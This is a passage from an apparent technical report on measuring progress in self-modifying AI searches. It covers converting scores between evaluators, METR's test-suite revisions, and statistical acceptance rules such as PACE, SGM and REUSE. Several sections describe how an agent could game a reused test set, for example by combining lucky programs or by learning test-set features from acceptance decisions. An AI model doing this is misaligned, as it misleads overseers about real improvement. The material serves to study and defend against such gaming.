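Iacob and colleagues deleted the scores of retired evaluators rather than trying to convert them. A search can work without old scores because it only has to choose what to modify next. But people who want to know how much the system has improved since the start need to connect the old scores to the new ones. They can run the new evaluator on old versions of the system, or apply both evaluators to the same items and estimate a formula that converts one evaluator's scores into the other's.

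### Re-scoring old versions

Re-scoring fills in missing cells of the cross-scoring table. If a search changed its evaluator after version a5, people can re-score a0, a3 and a5 with the new evaluator and compare them with a9 under the new criterion alone. This requires no assumption about how the two scales relate. It works even when the evaluators disagree about which version is best, although the answer then holds only for the new criterion. The starting version, a0, is usually the most useful one to re-score, because total progress is measured from it.

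If a new judge scores the same kind of output as the old one, people only need to have saved the old version's papers, programs or transcripts. If the tasks changed, they have to run the old version again, so they need its code, prompts, tools and settings, and the language model it ran on.

The language model is often the hardest part to keep, because its supplier can withdraw it. METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, revised its main test suite in January 2026. It had estimates for 33 models from the old suite but produced new ones for only 14 (METR, 2026). Some of the others were no longer publicly available, and some, such as GPT-2 and GPT-3, would have needed major changes to their scaffolds. METR also left out models that were far from the frontier when they were released.

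### Converting with shared items

Suppose that three frozen versions have scores from both evaluators:

| Version | Old scale | New scale |
|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 31 |
| B | 50 | 39 |
| C | 60 | 47 |

The simplest conversion matches the averages and the spreads. The old scores have a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 10, and the new ones have a mean of 39 and a standard deviation of 8, so

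new = 39 + (8/10) × (old − 50) = 0.8 × old − 1

The formula fits all three versions exactly. If a later version D has only a new score, 55, the formula gives (55 + 1)/0.8 = 70 on the old scale. But the highest new score used to fit the formula is 47, so the formula is untested at 55. For example, if the old evaluator never gives more than 65, no version could score 70 on it.

Suppose someone runs the new evaluator on version E, which scored 70 on the old scale. The formula predicts 55, but E scores 43. The search had selected E over many rounds for scoring well on the old evaluator, and some of what E learned doesn't raise its score on the new one.

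Fitting a new line to A, B, C and E gives roughly new = 0.44 × old + 15.8. This line misses all four by 1.2 to 4.8 points, and it would convert D's score to 89 instead of 70. A more flexible curve would not help, because C scores higher than E on the new scale but lower on the old one. No conversion in which a higher old score always means a higher new score can fit both.

People who estimate a conversion between evaluators' scores should therefore test it on versions that weren't used to fit it, including some that the old evaluator had selected strongly.

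Selection can also distort a conversion even when no version has exploited anything. In the earlier example of a 60-task test, luck accounted for about 3 points of a leader's 10-point lead. On a new test of the same difficulty, such leaders would score about 3 points lower on average, and someone might conclude that the new test was stricter. Rerunning the leaders under both evaluators avoids this mistake.

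To estimate a conversion between judges, people need the saved outputs and the old judge's score for each one. The new judge can then grade the same outputs, even if the old judge no longer exists. To link two test suites, people need results for each task, because an overall average doesn't show how a version did on the tasks that both suites contain. Suppose version F scored 50% on an old suite and version G scored 50% on a new one. If F solved 40% of the shared tasks and G solved 55%, G is probably better and the new suite is probably harder.

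### What educational testing requires of a conversion

Examination boards have long faced the same problem. An admissions test uses different questions on each date so that candidates can't learn the answers in advance, but universities need to compare the results. *Equating* adjusts scores for differences in difficulty between two forms of a test, so that the scores are interchangeable. *Linking* is the broader term for relating scores on two tests, including tests too different to equate.

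In a paper published in 2000, Neil Dorans and Paul Holland set out five conditions for equating:

- Both tests measure the same quality.
- Both tests are equally reliable.
- Converting a score to the other scale and back gives the original score.
- It makes no difference to a test taker which of the two tests they take.
- The conversion is the same for every group of test takers.

Ordinary statistical prediction doesn't meet the condition about converting back and forth. Suppose two tests have the same spread and a correlation of 0.8. The best prediction for someone 10 points above average on one test is 8 points above average on the other. Predicting back from 8 gives 6.4, not the original 10. Prediction is useful for guessing a missing score, but it pulls scores towards the average and would understate the lead of an exceptional version.

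Reliability matters even if two tests are equally hard on average. If an acceptance rule requires a score of at least 50%, a version that solves 40% of tasks in the long run has a 37% chance of passing a 10-task test, but less than a 1% chance of passing a 200-task test. No adjustment of the scores can make the two tests interchangeable.

Self-modifying systems are most likely to violate the last condition. In the example, versions that had adapted to the old evaluator would need a different conversion from those that had not. To check for this, people can estimate the conversion separately for different lineages, or for early and late versions, and compare the formulas.

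A frozen version of an AI system can take two tests from the same starting state, as long as its memory is reset in between. Pupils lack this advantage because they may tire or learn from the first test, so examiners often give the tests to separate groups.

### The 1986 reading anomaly

Shared questions are not enough if the conditions around them change. One example comes from the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), which tests samples of pupils across the United States to follow trends in what they know. Its 1986 reading results showed a drop since 1984 among 9- and 17-year-olds that was too large to be believable over two years.

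The two assessments shared many reading questions, which analysts used to put both years on one scale. But in the 1986 booklets, these questions appeared in a different order, beside questions on different subjects, and with a different time limit. The analysis treated the shared questions as equally hard in both years, so any effect of the new booklets looked like a change in the pupils.

To separate the two, NAEP ran *bridge studies* in 1988. It gave the 1984 booklets to one random group of pupils and the 1986 booklets to another. Since chance decided who got which, the groups should read equally well on average, and the comparison works as follows:

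effect of the test = (1986 booklets, 1988 pupils) − (1984 booklets, 1988 pupils)

change in pupils = (1984 booklets, 1988 pupils) − (1984 booklets, 1984 pupils)

To use invented numbers, if the reported drop from 1984 to 1986 had been 10 points and the 1988 groups had differed by 7, about 7 points of the drop would have come from the booklets and 3 from the pupils. The real studies also attributed a substantial part of the drop to changes in the test. Albert Beaton and Rebecca Zwick, who reported on the anomaly in 1990, concluded that people who want to measure change should not change the measure.

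The same design works for AI systems. When developers change a time limit or the software that runs the tests, they can keep the old set-up for a while and run the same versions of the system under both. This takes some extra computation and has to be done while the old set-up still works.

### How errors build up along a chain

A long search may change its evaluator many times. If it has used ten evaluators, people can convert scores from the first to the second, from the second to the third and so on, through nine links. Each link has some error. If the errors are independent and each has a standard deviation of 1 point, their variances add up, so the error of the whole chain is

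√(1² + 1² + … + 1²) = √9 = 3 points

A direct link between the first and tenth evaluators would have an error of 1 point if it were as accurate as each of the other links. The same would be true of a direct link between the first and hundredth evaluators, because errors don't accumulate when each evaluator is linked directly to a fixed base.

If two judges each accept about half of the outputs and grade separate samples, each needs to grade about 5,000 outputs for a link accurate to 1 point. If they grade the same outputs and disagree on a tenth of them, about 1,000 are enough.

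The chain is less accurate if its errors go in the same direction. Nine links that each overstate progress by 1 point overstate it by 9 points in total. This can easily happen when people estimate each link from the current top-scoring versions. Those versions have adapted to the outgoing evaluator, so their scores drop more at the switch than other versions' scores would. The new evaluator then appears stricter than it is, and the link adjusts later versions' scores upward too much.

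Economists call a similar problem *chain drift*. A price index follows the cost of a basket of goods. Because people's purchases change, statisticians may update the basket every month and multiply the monthly changes together. Suppose shoppers buy only coffee and tea, and coffee is on sale in the second month:

| Month | Price of coffee | Price of tea | Packets of coffee bought | Packets of tea bought |
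|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 30 | 5 |
| 3 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 10 | 10 |

The first month's basket costs 20 before the sale and 15 during it, so the index falls to 0.75. The second month's basket costs 20 during the sale and 35 afterwards, a rise by a factor of 1.75. Multiplying the two gives 0.75 × 1.75 = 1.31. The chained index therefore shows a 31% rise, although both prices are back to what they were in the first month. Comparing the third month directly with the first correctly shows no change.

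This error comes from changing the weights in response to the prices, so more data wouldn't reduce it. A search does something similar if it chooses each new set of tasks based on what its current versions do well or badly.

A fixed base is less useful when the new tasks are so hard that the first version solves none of them, because its score of zero gives little information about how the scales relate. People may then need a stronger version from the middle of the search as a second base. Still, a direct link with an error of 2 points is more accurate than a chain of more than four links with independent errors of 1 point each.

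### METR changes its test suite

METR's measurements show how these problems arise in current practice. It reports a model's *50% time horizon*, the length of task that the model is predicted to complete half the time. Length here means how long a human expert needs for the task, and has nothing to do with how long the model works. According to METR (2026), the estimate comes from fitting the curve

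p = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)), where x = β(log h − log t)

Here p is the chance of success on a task that takes a human t minutes, h is the model's horizon, and β determines how quickly success declines as tasks get longer. When t = h, x is zero and p is 50%.

*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) describes this as a form of *item-response theory*, the branch of statistics that estimates the ability of test takers and the difficulty of questions from the same set of answers. METR ties a task's difficulty to the time humans take to complete it, which doesn't depend on the test suite, so in principle two different suites should give a model the same time horizon.

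In practice they don't quite. In January 2026, METR went from 170 tasks to 228 by adding 73 and removing 15. It also revised the description or the human time of 53 others, so 102 of the old tasks stayed entirely unchanged. These are the horizons in minutes for seven models with estimates from both suites:

| Model | Old suite | New suite | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (0314) | 5.4 | 3.5 | −35% |
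| GPT-4 (1106) | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 56 | 60 | +7% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86 | 101 | +18% |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |

Claude Opus 4.5's horizon rose from 4 hours 49 minutes to 5 hours 20 minutes without any change to the model. The seven models rank in the same order in both columns, but no single factor converts one column into the other. The weakest models' horizons shrank and the stronger models' grew, which widened the gap between them. From the older GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.5, the horizon doubled 5.7 times on the old suite and 6.5 times on the new one.

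METR had also changed the software it used to run the tests, and it checked the effect of that change separately, much as NAEP did with its booklets. On the old tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 289 minutes with the old software and 270 with the new. Switching to the new tasks then raised it to 320. Both changes are small compared with the uncertainty, since the 95% interval for the new estimate runs from 170 to 729 minutes. In a more sensitive task-by-task comparison, GPT-4o and o3 did significantly better with the old software.

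The new suite also made progress look faster. For models since 2023, the horizon's doubling time fell from 165 days to 131. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty and so reflect a slightly different trend.

To cover the full period since 2019, METR had to combine its new estimates with the old ones for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. The combined trend has a doubling time of 196 days, the same as before. Both calculations use the same numbers for the earliest models, which weakens the agreement as evidence. Nobody knows how these models would score on the new suite.

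Readers can easily mistake such a revision for a change in AI progress. *METR Time Horizons*, a commentary on the update, said the estimates of AI progress had "gotten a lot faster" and compared the new pace with METR's earlier doubling time of seven months. The old suite already gave a doubling time of 109 days for models since 2024, and the new suite gives 89 days. Most of the difference between seven months and 89 days therefore comes from looking only at recent models, and about 20 days come from the new suite.

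### A correction to the formula

The criterion changed again in March 2026, although the tasks and models stayed the same. METR found that its software penalised steep curves, which made the fitted curves too shallow. Correcting this lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20% and had less effect on earlier ones. Because the mistake was in the analysis, METR could recompute the estimates from results it already had.

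*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR's page of current estimates, lists this correction in a dated log and shows results from the two suites as separate series. Readers who have copied figures from the page can use the log to check whether those figures predate the correction. METR added Claude Opus 4.6 in February and GPT-5.4 in April, so comparing the figures first published for each would mix two formulas.

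Claude Opus 4.6 also shows how much a score can depend on the formula when few tasks are hard enough. Its horizon was about 12 hours, but when METR changed the data so that the model succeeded at every task shorter than 15 minutes, the horizon fell to 9 hours. Removing the model's occasional failures on easy tasks made the whole curve steeper, so it fell to 50% at a shorter task length. A search that used this estimate as its score could therefore reject a version for becoming more reliable on easy tasks.

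The suite has no tasks longer than 30 hours, so it does little to constrain high estimates. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, notes that the interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours and concludes that the apparent acceleration at the time might have been a statistical artefact. METR now warns that the suite's measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

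Some errors matter less for trends than for single scores. If every human time were too long by the same factor, every horizon would be too long by that factor, but the number of doublings between two models would stay the same. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data, treating the human times as uncertain. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people shifted the horizons by a factor of 2.3, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The analysis could not test whether METR had used stronger people for the harder tasks, which could change the trend.

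Equal distances on the scale may still represent unequal gains in ability. Nguyen and Fithian estimated how difficulty for AI rises with human time without assuming the shape of the curve. Across 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, difficulty hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes but rose steadily for shorter and longer tasks. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

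### One index from many benchmarks

The research institute Epoch AI links benchmarks without using human time. Its Epoch Capabilities Index rests on a statistical model from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, which Ho and colleagues published in 2025. The model predicts the score of AI system m on benchmark b as

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)), where x = α_b(C_m − D_b)

C_m is the system's capability, D_b is the benchmark's difficulty, and α_b is how sharply scores on it rise with capability. A computer finds the values that best fit all the known scores at once. Not every system has to take every benchmark, as long as enough systems have taken more than one.

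Suppose that α is 1 for both an old benchmark and a new one, and that three systems have these scores:

| System | Old benchmark | New benchmark | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 50% | 12% | 0 |
| Q | 88% | 50% | 2 |
| R | not tested | 88% | 4 |

Suppose P's capability is set at 0. P scores 50% on the old benchmark, so that benchmark's difficulty is also 0. Q scores 88% on the old benchmark, which gives it a capability of 2, and 50% on the new one, so the new benchmark's difficulty is 2. R scores 88% on the new benchmark, which gives it a capability of 4. Under the model, R would score about 98% on the old benchmark, where it would be hard to tell R from a still better system.

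As with utility functions, the data don't determine the zero or the unit of this scale. Epoch AI sets both by assigning scores to two reference models, 130 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 to GPT-5. Nguyen and Fithian point out that the index can combine many benchmarks because it doesn't use an outside measure such as human time, but that this also makes its values harder to interpret.

Some conclusions don't depend on the choice of zero and unit. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) used Anthropic's own version of the index. It estimated that the scores of Anthropic's models had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express's *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026). Changing the unit multiplies both growth rates by the same number, so their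 ratio stays at 1.9. But the ratio assumes that a point represents the same gain everywhere on the scale, and whether it does depends on the shape of the curve.

The same method could link the evaluators of a self-modifying search, with versions in place of AI systems and evaluators in place of benchmarks. An ordinary search would not provide the necessary data, because each version has a score only from the evaluator of its own epoch. Having every evaluator score a few common versions, including the first, would connect the epochs without a long chain of links from one evaluator to the next.

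The model also assumes that one number describes a system's ability on all the benchmarks. If a search optimises for a single benchmark, the fitted capability rises somewhat even when nothing else has improved. Comparing the predicted scores with the real ones can reveal this. If a version is predicted to score 60% on every benchmark but gets 85% on one and 52% on the others, it has probably adapted to that one.

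### When to leave the scales separate

A formula can always be fitted to two sets of scores, even if they measure different things. A test of whether programs run and a test of whether other programmers can maintain them may give similar rankings, because better coders tend to do well on both. But this relation can disappear as soon as a search optimises for one of the tests.

METR has found a similar difference in its own field. Its tasks have success criteria that a computer can check, and agents' performance dropped substantially when METR judged their work as a whole. METR updated its measurements again in November 2026, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update added much longer and more open-ended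 tasks. One of the tasks that required judgement was to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the models' evaluations useful. A model's time horizon on coding tasks would have predicted this result poorly, so converting between the two would hide the most informative finding.

Scores also shouldn't be converted when two evaluators rank the shared versions differently, as with C and E above. People should first check whether the disagreement is due to chance. If two versions are 3 points apart and each score has a standard error of 3.5 points, their order could easily reverse by chance, and more tasks or repeated runs may resolve the disagreement. If it persists, the two scores should stay separate, because any converted score would favour one evaluator's ranking and hide that choice in a formula.

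## How can an acceptance rule stay reliable over many revisions?

As long as the criterion stays fixed, a search can compare each new version with its parent on the same scale. But it estimates both scores from a limited number of tasks, so a comparison can be wrong. Because the search makes many comparisons, a rule that rarely errs in any one of them can still err many times in a run.

### Small errors and small allowances add up

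Suppose a search tests 100 modifications that make no difference, and its rule has a 5% chance of accepting each one. On average the rule accepts five, and if the tests are independent, the chance that it accepts at least one is over 99%.

The usual remedy is the *Bonferroni correction*, which divides the error allowance by the number of tests. At 0.05% per test, the chance that any of the 100 worthless modifications passes is at most 5%. But the correction requires knowing the number of tests in advance, and a stricter test also rejects more good modifications.

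If an acceptance rule tolerates small declines, losses can add up even when every score is exact. Some tolerance is useful because scores are noisy, and a rule without it would reject many harmless changes. But if each version may score half a point below its parent, a lineage can lose 20 points in 40 steps. The sealed audit in the Atari experiments had such a tolerance. With ρ set at 0.1, an audit score of 14 could fall to 4.9 over ten accepted edits. *Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work by Feng, Emerson and Simon on medical prediction software, which calls this gradual decline *bio-creep*.

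An acceptance rule can limit cumulative losses by comparing each new version with a fixed ancestor as well as its parent. If a version may score at most half a point below its parent and at most one point below the ancestor, the lineage can never end up more than one point below the ancestor, however many revisions it goes through. But if scores have risen from 50 to 70, a comparison with the first version would still let them fall gradually to 49. To protect such gains, people can move the reference to a later version after a well-supported improvement. If they move it after every acceptance, the reference is always the parent, and small losses can add up again.

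### Why a reused test set loses its value

The Bonferroni calculation assumes that nobody chose the modifications by looking at results on the same tasks. A search that reuses one test set violates this assumption even if the agent never sees the tasks themselves, because earlier scores influence which modifications come next.

Suppose an agent writes 200 programs that answer yes-or-no questions by arbitrary rules, and learns each program's score on the same 1,000 questions. About 100 of them score above 50% by luck, averaging 51.3%. The agent combines these into one program that answers by majority vote. The combined program scores about 60% on the 1,000 questions, because each of its parts is right slightly more often than wrong on those questions. On new questions it would score about 50%.

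A Bonferroni correction for 201 tests would not detect this, because the ten-point lead is more than six standard errors. A lead that large would be overwhelming evidence if the agent had written the program before it saw any scores. Avrim Blum and Moritz Hardt used an attack of this type in 2015 to show how competitors could move up a public leaderboard without learning anything about the task.

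### Two ways to reuse a test set safely

One approach is to limit what each answer reveals about the test data. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) presents a *reusable holdout*, a set of examples that analysts can query only through an algorithm called Thresholdout. The analysts have full access to a separate training set. When they ask for a program's accuracy, Thresholdout computes it on both sets. If the two figures are close, it returns the training-set figure. If they differ by more than a slightly randomised threshold, it returns the holdout figure with random noise added and deducts one unit from a budget. It stops answering when the budget runs out.

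In the example, Thresholdout would mostly return the training scores of the 200 programs. The agent could still build a program that scored 60% on the training set, but Thresholdout would report a figure near 50%.

The guarantee comes from *differential privacy*. Because of the noise, replacing any one holdout example would barely change the probability of any series of answers, so the answers reveal little about the holdout's peculiarities. With high probability, every answer is close to the true value. The holdout has to grow only with the logarithm of the number of questions, but faster with the budget, which counts how often the training set proved misleading.

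Blum and Hardt's *Ladder* is a simpler method designed for leaderboards. If a submission beats the previous best score by a set step, the Ladder publishes the new score, rounded to a multiple of that step. Otherwise it repeats the previous best. With a step of five points, the published score would hardly ever change while the agent submitted its 200 guessing programs, so the agent couldn't tell which of them had been lucky.

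*Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2014) explains that the Ladder's guarantee depends on the length of the record of its answers. With five-point steps, the best score can rise at most 20 times from 0% to 100%, which limits the number of possible records and how much any of them can reveal about the test set. The published score therefore stays close to the true best score, even after many submissions. The error bound shrinks roughly with the cube root of the number of test examples, so halving it takes about eight times as many examples. The Ladder doesn't give accurate scores for submissions that fail to take the lead, and a search that also picks parents from weaker versions would need those scores.

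Reuse has often done less harm in practice than these worst cases suggest. Chen and colleagues cite studies of the image benchmark ImageNet and of competitions on the platform Kaggle. For the ImageNet study, Benjamin Recht and colleagues collected new test pictures using the original procedure. Models scored 11 to 14 percentage points lower on the new pictures but ranked in nearly the same order, which would be surprising if the later models had mainly adapted to the old pictures.

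*Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust* (Sun, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) reports similar evidence from 30 self-improvement searches of 200 rounds each. The rule kept the version that scored highest on a reused set of 2,000 examples. The final versions gained about 7.5 percentage points on that set and 7.0 on a much larger unused set. Ordinary proposals aren't designed to exploit the test set, but a search with more rounds, fewer test examples or a more capable agent could overfit more.

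### PACE: a limit for each modification

The simplest of the recent rules for self-modification controls the error of one decision at a time. *PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) proposes a test that works like a bet. The search runs the current version and the proposed one on the same tasks, and ignores every task that both solve or both fail. The bet starts with a wealth of 1, which grows by 50% each time only the new version solves a task and falls by 50% each time only the current version does. The search accepts the new version if the wealth reaches 20.

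Eight wins in a row are enough to multiply the stake by 20, since 1.5⁸ is about 25.6. With one loss, it takes ten wins. If the new version is no better, the bet is at best fair, and the chance that a fair bet ever multiplies its stake by 20 is at most 1 in 20. This limit holds no matter when the search stops, so the search can end a clear comparison early.

The 5% limit applies to each modification separately, so 100 worthless modifications in one run could still produce five false acceptances. The limit also assumes that a worthless modification has no more than an even chance of winning each deciding task, whatever happened on earlier tasks. A modification designed around earlier results on the same tasks can violate this assumption, and ZayxShawn leaves the effect of such reuse to be tested by experiment.

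In the experiments, small Qwen2.5 models solved grade-school mathematics problems, and a separate language model proposed one change to their prompt per round. The search reused 40 problems to decide which changes to accept, and 120 others were kept for checking those decisions. In one set-up, the starting prompt contained a harmful instruction, so removing it was a known improvement. With the 3-billion-parameter model, a rule that accepted any higher score made three changes per run, and 30% of them brought no improvement on the checking problems. PACE made one change per run, removing the harmful instruction. A paired test with a fixed number of problems did just as well, so the benefit here came from requiring evidence before accepting a change rather than from PACE's use of betting.

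In another set-up, no large improvement was available and the models' answers varied at random. The rule that accepted any higher score made 13 to 21 changes per run, while PACE made fewer than one. Those 13 to 21 changes lowered the smallest model's accuracy by about five points.

PACE's drawback is smaller gains. When ZayxShawn replaced the harmful instruction with a milder one, removing the milder instruction raised the score by 18 points. PACE gained 14 points on average, while the rule that accepted any higher score gained all 18, although 17% of the changes it accepted were harmful.

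### The Statistical Gödel Machine: one allowance for the whole run

Schmidhuber's Gödel machine avoids false acceptances by requiring a proof for each rewrite. In *Gödel Machines*, he also considered error-prone hardware, on which a proof could show only that a statement holds with some probability. Wu and colleagues' Statistical Gödel Machine (SGM) relaxes the requirement further, accepting a modification if a statistical test shows that the modified version scores higher than the current one on a stated kind of task. Unlike the original machine's proof, this test does not establish that accepting now is better than continuing to search.

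The SGM divides one error allowance, δ, among all the tests it will ever run. One valid choice for test number k is

α_k = δ / (k(k + 1))

With δ = 0.05, the first test gets an error allowance of 2.5%, the second 0.83% and the tenth 0.045%. These allowances add up to no more than 5% even over an endless series, so the chance that the run ever accepts a non-improving modification is at most 5%. The number of tests doesn't have to be set in advance, but the count must include every test, even failed and interrupted ones.

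The guarantee requires valid new evidence for every test, so the search fixes the candidate before drawing new tasks and running both versions on them. The guarantee also requires that the agent can't alter the evaluator, the test data or the record of how much allowance remains.

Wu and colleagues tested the rule on a small numerical problem for which they knew the true quality of every version. A simpler rule, which accepted any version with a higher score on eight sampled tasks, made at least one false acceptance in 76.5% of 2,000 runs. The SGM made none and had a final success rate of 77.7%, compared with 75.8% for the simpler rule, but it needed 8.9 times as many evaluations. Testing each modification separately at the 5% level also produced no false acceptances, and it used fewer evaluations than the SGM and had a marginally higher success rate.

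In four simulated settings, the shared allowance reduced errors. At most 0.20% of runs had a false acceptance, compared with 3.35% to 3.95% for separate 5% tests. But nearly all of the errors it prevented were acceptances of modifications that had no effect, not harmful ones. The SGM also missed more good modifications and finished with lower performance in all four settings. In one, it accepted 5.03 good modifications per run, compared with 5.36 for the separate tests, and used about 20% more evaluations.

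The loss grows as the allowance shrinks. In the same simulations, the test detected a certain small improvement 29% of the time at the 5% level, but only 4.6% of the time as the tenth test in a run. In that tenth position, even the best possible test with the same number of observations would have detected it less than 15% of the time. Wu and colleagues also prove that a run with a fixed total allowance will accept only finitely many modifications if there is a fixed limit on the strength of the new evidence in each test. To keep improving indefinitely, a search would need ever larger tests or a valid way to share evidence between them.

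They also used the rule to train an image classifier. It accepted a lower learning rate that raised accuracy by 11.9 points on 25,000 sampled test images. It then rejected a second change, which gained 0.43 points on the development images but lost 0.02 points in the test. This shows the procedure works in practice, but two decisions are too few to establish its error rate.

### REUSE: one allowance and one test set

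Using new tasks for every test can take a lot of resources. Sun and colleagues designed REUSE to give a similar guarantee for a whole run with a single test set. The agent may use development data freely, but all it learns about the test set is whether the search accepted each proposal. The sealed audit in the Atari experiments similarly limited what the agent learned. REUSE also accounts for the information about the test set that even yes-or-no decisions reveal.

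Suppose the search tests one modification per round and has accepted three in the first nine rounds. Those three acceptances could have fallen in 84 different ways. Each of the 84 histories leads to a particular proposal in round ten, and that proposal doesn't depend on the test set in any other way. REUSE therefore sets its threshold as if it were testing all 84 proposals. If t is the round, p is the number of earlier acceptances and K is the number of candidates per round, the allowance for each comparison is

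δ = α / [ t(t + 1) · (p + 1)(p + 2) · C(t − 1, p) · K^(p+1) ]

where α is the allowance for the run and C(t − 1, p) counts the ways to place p acceptances among the earlier rounds. REUSE spends half of δ on deciding whether to accept, and the other half on estimating how much the modification improves the system. The decision uses a *sign test*, which counts the tasks that only one version solves and computes how likely the new version's share of wins would be if each were a coin toss.

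The table below compares the three rules at α = 0.05. The REUSE row assumes one candidate per round and three acceptances before the tenth test.

| Rule | Error allowed in first test | Error allowed in tenth test | What has at most a 5% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| PACE | 5% | 5% | Accepting one particular worthless modification |
| SGM | 2.5% | 0.045% | Any false acceptance in the run, with new evidence for each test |
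| REUSE | 0.63% | 0.000014% | Any false acceptance in the run, with one test set |

If the two versions differ on 100 tasks, REUSE requires the new one to win 63 of them in the first round and 76 in the tenth. If there are 2,000 tasks and the versions differ on a tenth of them, the smallest improvement it can reliably detect rises from about 2.3 points to 4.0.

Sun and colleagues prove that a broad class of threshold rules needs a similar increase. In their proof, an agent adds an arbitrary feature and a tiny real improvement to each proposal. It learns from the acceptances which features happen to suit the test set, then combines those features in a final proposal with no real improvement, much like the majority vote of lucky programs.

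In the live experiments, a language model adjusted the settings of a program that classifies forest types, with up to eight proposals per round. Sun and colleagues called a promotion false if the new version did no better than the old one on 50,000 unused examples. The table gives the results of 30 searches per rule with 2,000 test examples.

| Rule | False promotions | All promotions | Final gain on unused examples |
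|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the top scorer | 75 | 390 | 7.04 points |
| Keep the top scorer, with parents drawn from the best four | 89 | 429 | 6.72 points |
| Separate 5% tests | 4 | 193 | 6.45 points |
| 5% divided equally among all possible tests | 0 | 38 | 2.35 points |
| REUSE | 0 | 97 | 7.02 points |

The share of false promotions fell from up to 20.7% to zero, though with 97 promotions the true rate could still be about 3%. The separate 5% tests produced far fewer errors than their worst case allows, probably because most bad proposals were clearly worse than the current version and rarely passed by luck.

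The rule that divided 5% equally ignores reuse and also made no false promotions, so the experiment doesn't show that allowing for reuse was necessary. REUSE gained efficiency by submitting a candidate to the test set only after strong results on 20,000 development examples. A variant that submitted its best candidate in every round made one promotion per search instead of about three. Keeping the top scorer led to the same final gain as REUSE, so its false promotions did little lasting damage here.

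To check the test directly, Sun and colleagues used weaker development screening. REUSE then accepted 47 candidates and rejected all nine that brought no improvement. When they removed the test and accepted every submitted candidate, ten searches produced six false promotions.

REUSE also adds up cautious estimates of the accepted improvements, but the total can be far below the actual gain. In a separate set of ten searches, the average gain was 6.4 points, but the total guaranteed only 0.7. Comparing the latest version directly with the first can give a much better bound, because it subtracts one margin for uncertainty instead of one for every promotion. A fixed ancestor therefore helps measure progress as well as prevent gradual decline.

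### Rechecking earlier acceptances

PACE, the SGM and REUSE don't re-evaluate a modification after accepting it. The *success-story algorithm*, which Schmidhuber, Jieyu Zhao and Marco Wiering described in 1997, rechecks earlier acceptances against later reward. They intended it for an agent with a single uninterrupted life and no separate test set.

The algorithm records the time of each modification and the total reward up to that point. At each check, the average reward per step since the latest surviving modification must be higher than the average since the one before it, and so on back to the start. If not, the algorithm undoes the latest modification and checks the rest again.

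Suppose an agent has earned a total reward of 100 when it makes modification A at step 100, and 250 when it makes modification B at step 200. By step 300 the total is 330.

| Period | Reward per step |
|---|---|
| Since the start | 330 / 300 = 1.10 |
| Since A | 230 / 200 = 1.15 |
| Since B | 80 / 100 = 0.80 |

The algorithm undoes B and keeps A. If the total is only 390 at step 400, the average is 0.975 since the start but 0.967 since A, so the algorithm undoes A too.

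This rule credits a modification with everything that follows, including later modifications that it made possible. The agent can therefore undo a change that helps at first but does harm later. But the rule does not account for chance, and it compares different periods instead of running two versions on the same tasks. If rewards become scarcer for unrelated reasons, the agent may undo good modifications.

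A change of evaluator has the same effect in either direction. If a new evaluator had doubled all rewards from step 200, B would have earned 160 instead of 80. The three averages would have been 1.37, 1.55 and 1.60, so B would have survived despite being no better.

### What a new criterion does to the guarantee

The guarantees of PACE, the SGM and REUSE concern a hypothesis of the form V_k(b) > V_k(a). When the criterion changes from k to k′, the evidence for that hypothesis remains valid, but it doesn't establish that V_k′(b) > V_k′(a). Wu and colleagues state that a certificate issued under the old rule does not authorise a change to the evaluator. A version that passed every test may be worse than the first version under the new criterion, as in the earlier example of a0 to a3.

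The new criterion therefore needs its own baseline, so people have to re-score the current version and, to measure total progress, the first one.

It also needs new test tasks, drawn after people have settled the criterion. Regrading the old tasks isn't enough because the search has already used them to select the current version, and the results on them may have prompted the change of criterion. If people try several new rubrics on the old results and choose the one that makes the current version look best, they are again selecting for luck.

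If a search restarts its 5% error allowance after each of nine changes of criterion, it has ten allowances, and the chance of at least one false acceptance can reach 40% even if the epochs are independent. Wu and colleagues warn that restarting the allowance without a separate argument loses the original guarantee for the whole run. To keep the total at 5%, people can divide the allowance among epochs as the SGM divides it among tests. The third epoch would then receive 0.42%, and its first test 0.21%. Alternatively, they can give each epoch its own 5% and claim the guarantee only for that epoch.

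An acceptance rule with an error allowance protects against lucky scores but not against overoptimisation of a faulty proxy, so making the allowance smaller cannot correct an evaluator that misjudges the target.

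## What evidence shows that a line of self-modifications made progress?

An acceptance rule with a small error allowance makes a search unlikely to keep modifications that are worthless under one criterion. People usually want to conclude more from a rising curve, such as that the final system is better than the first, that the gains built up round by round, that the procedure would succeed again, or that the system has become better at improving itself. These claims need different evidence, and a change of criterion can undermine any of them.

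### Five claims behind one curve

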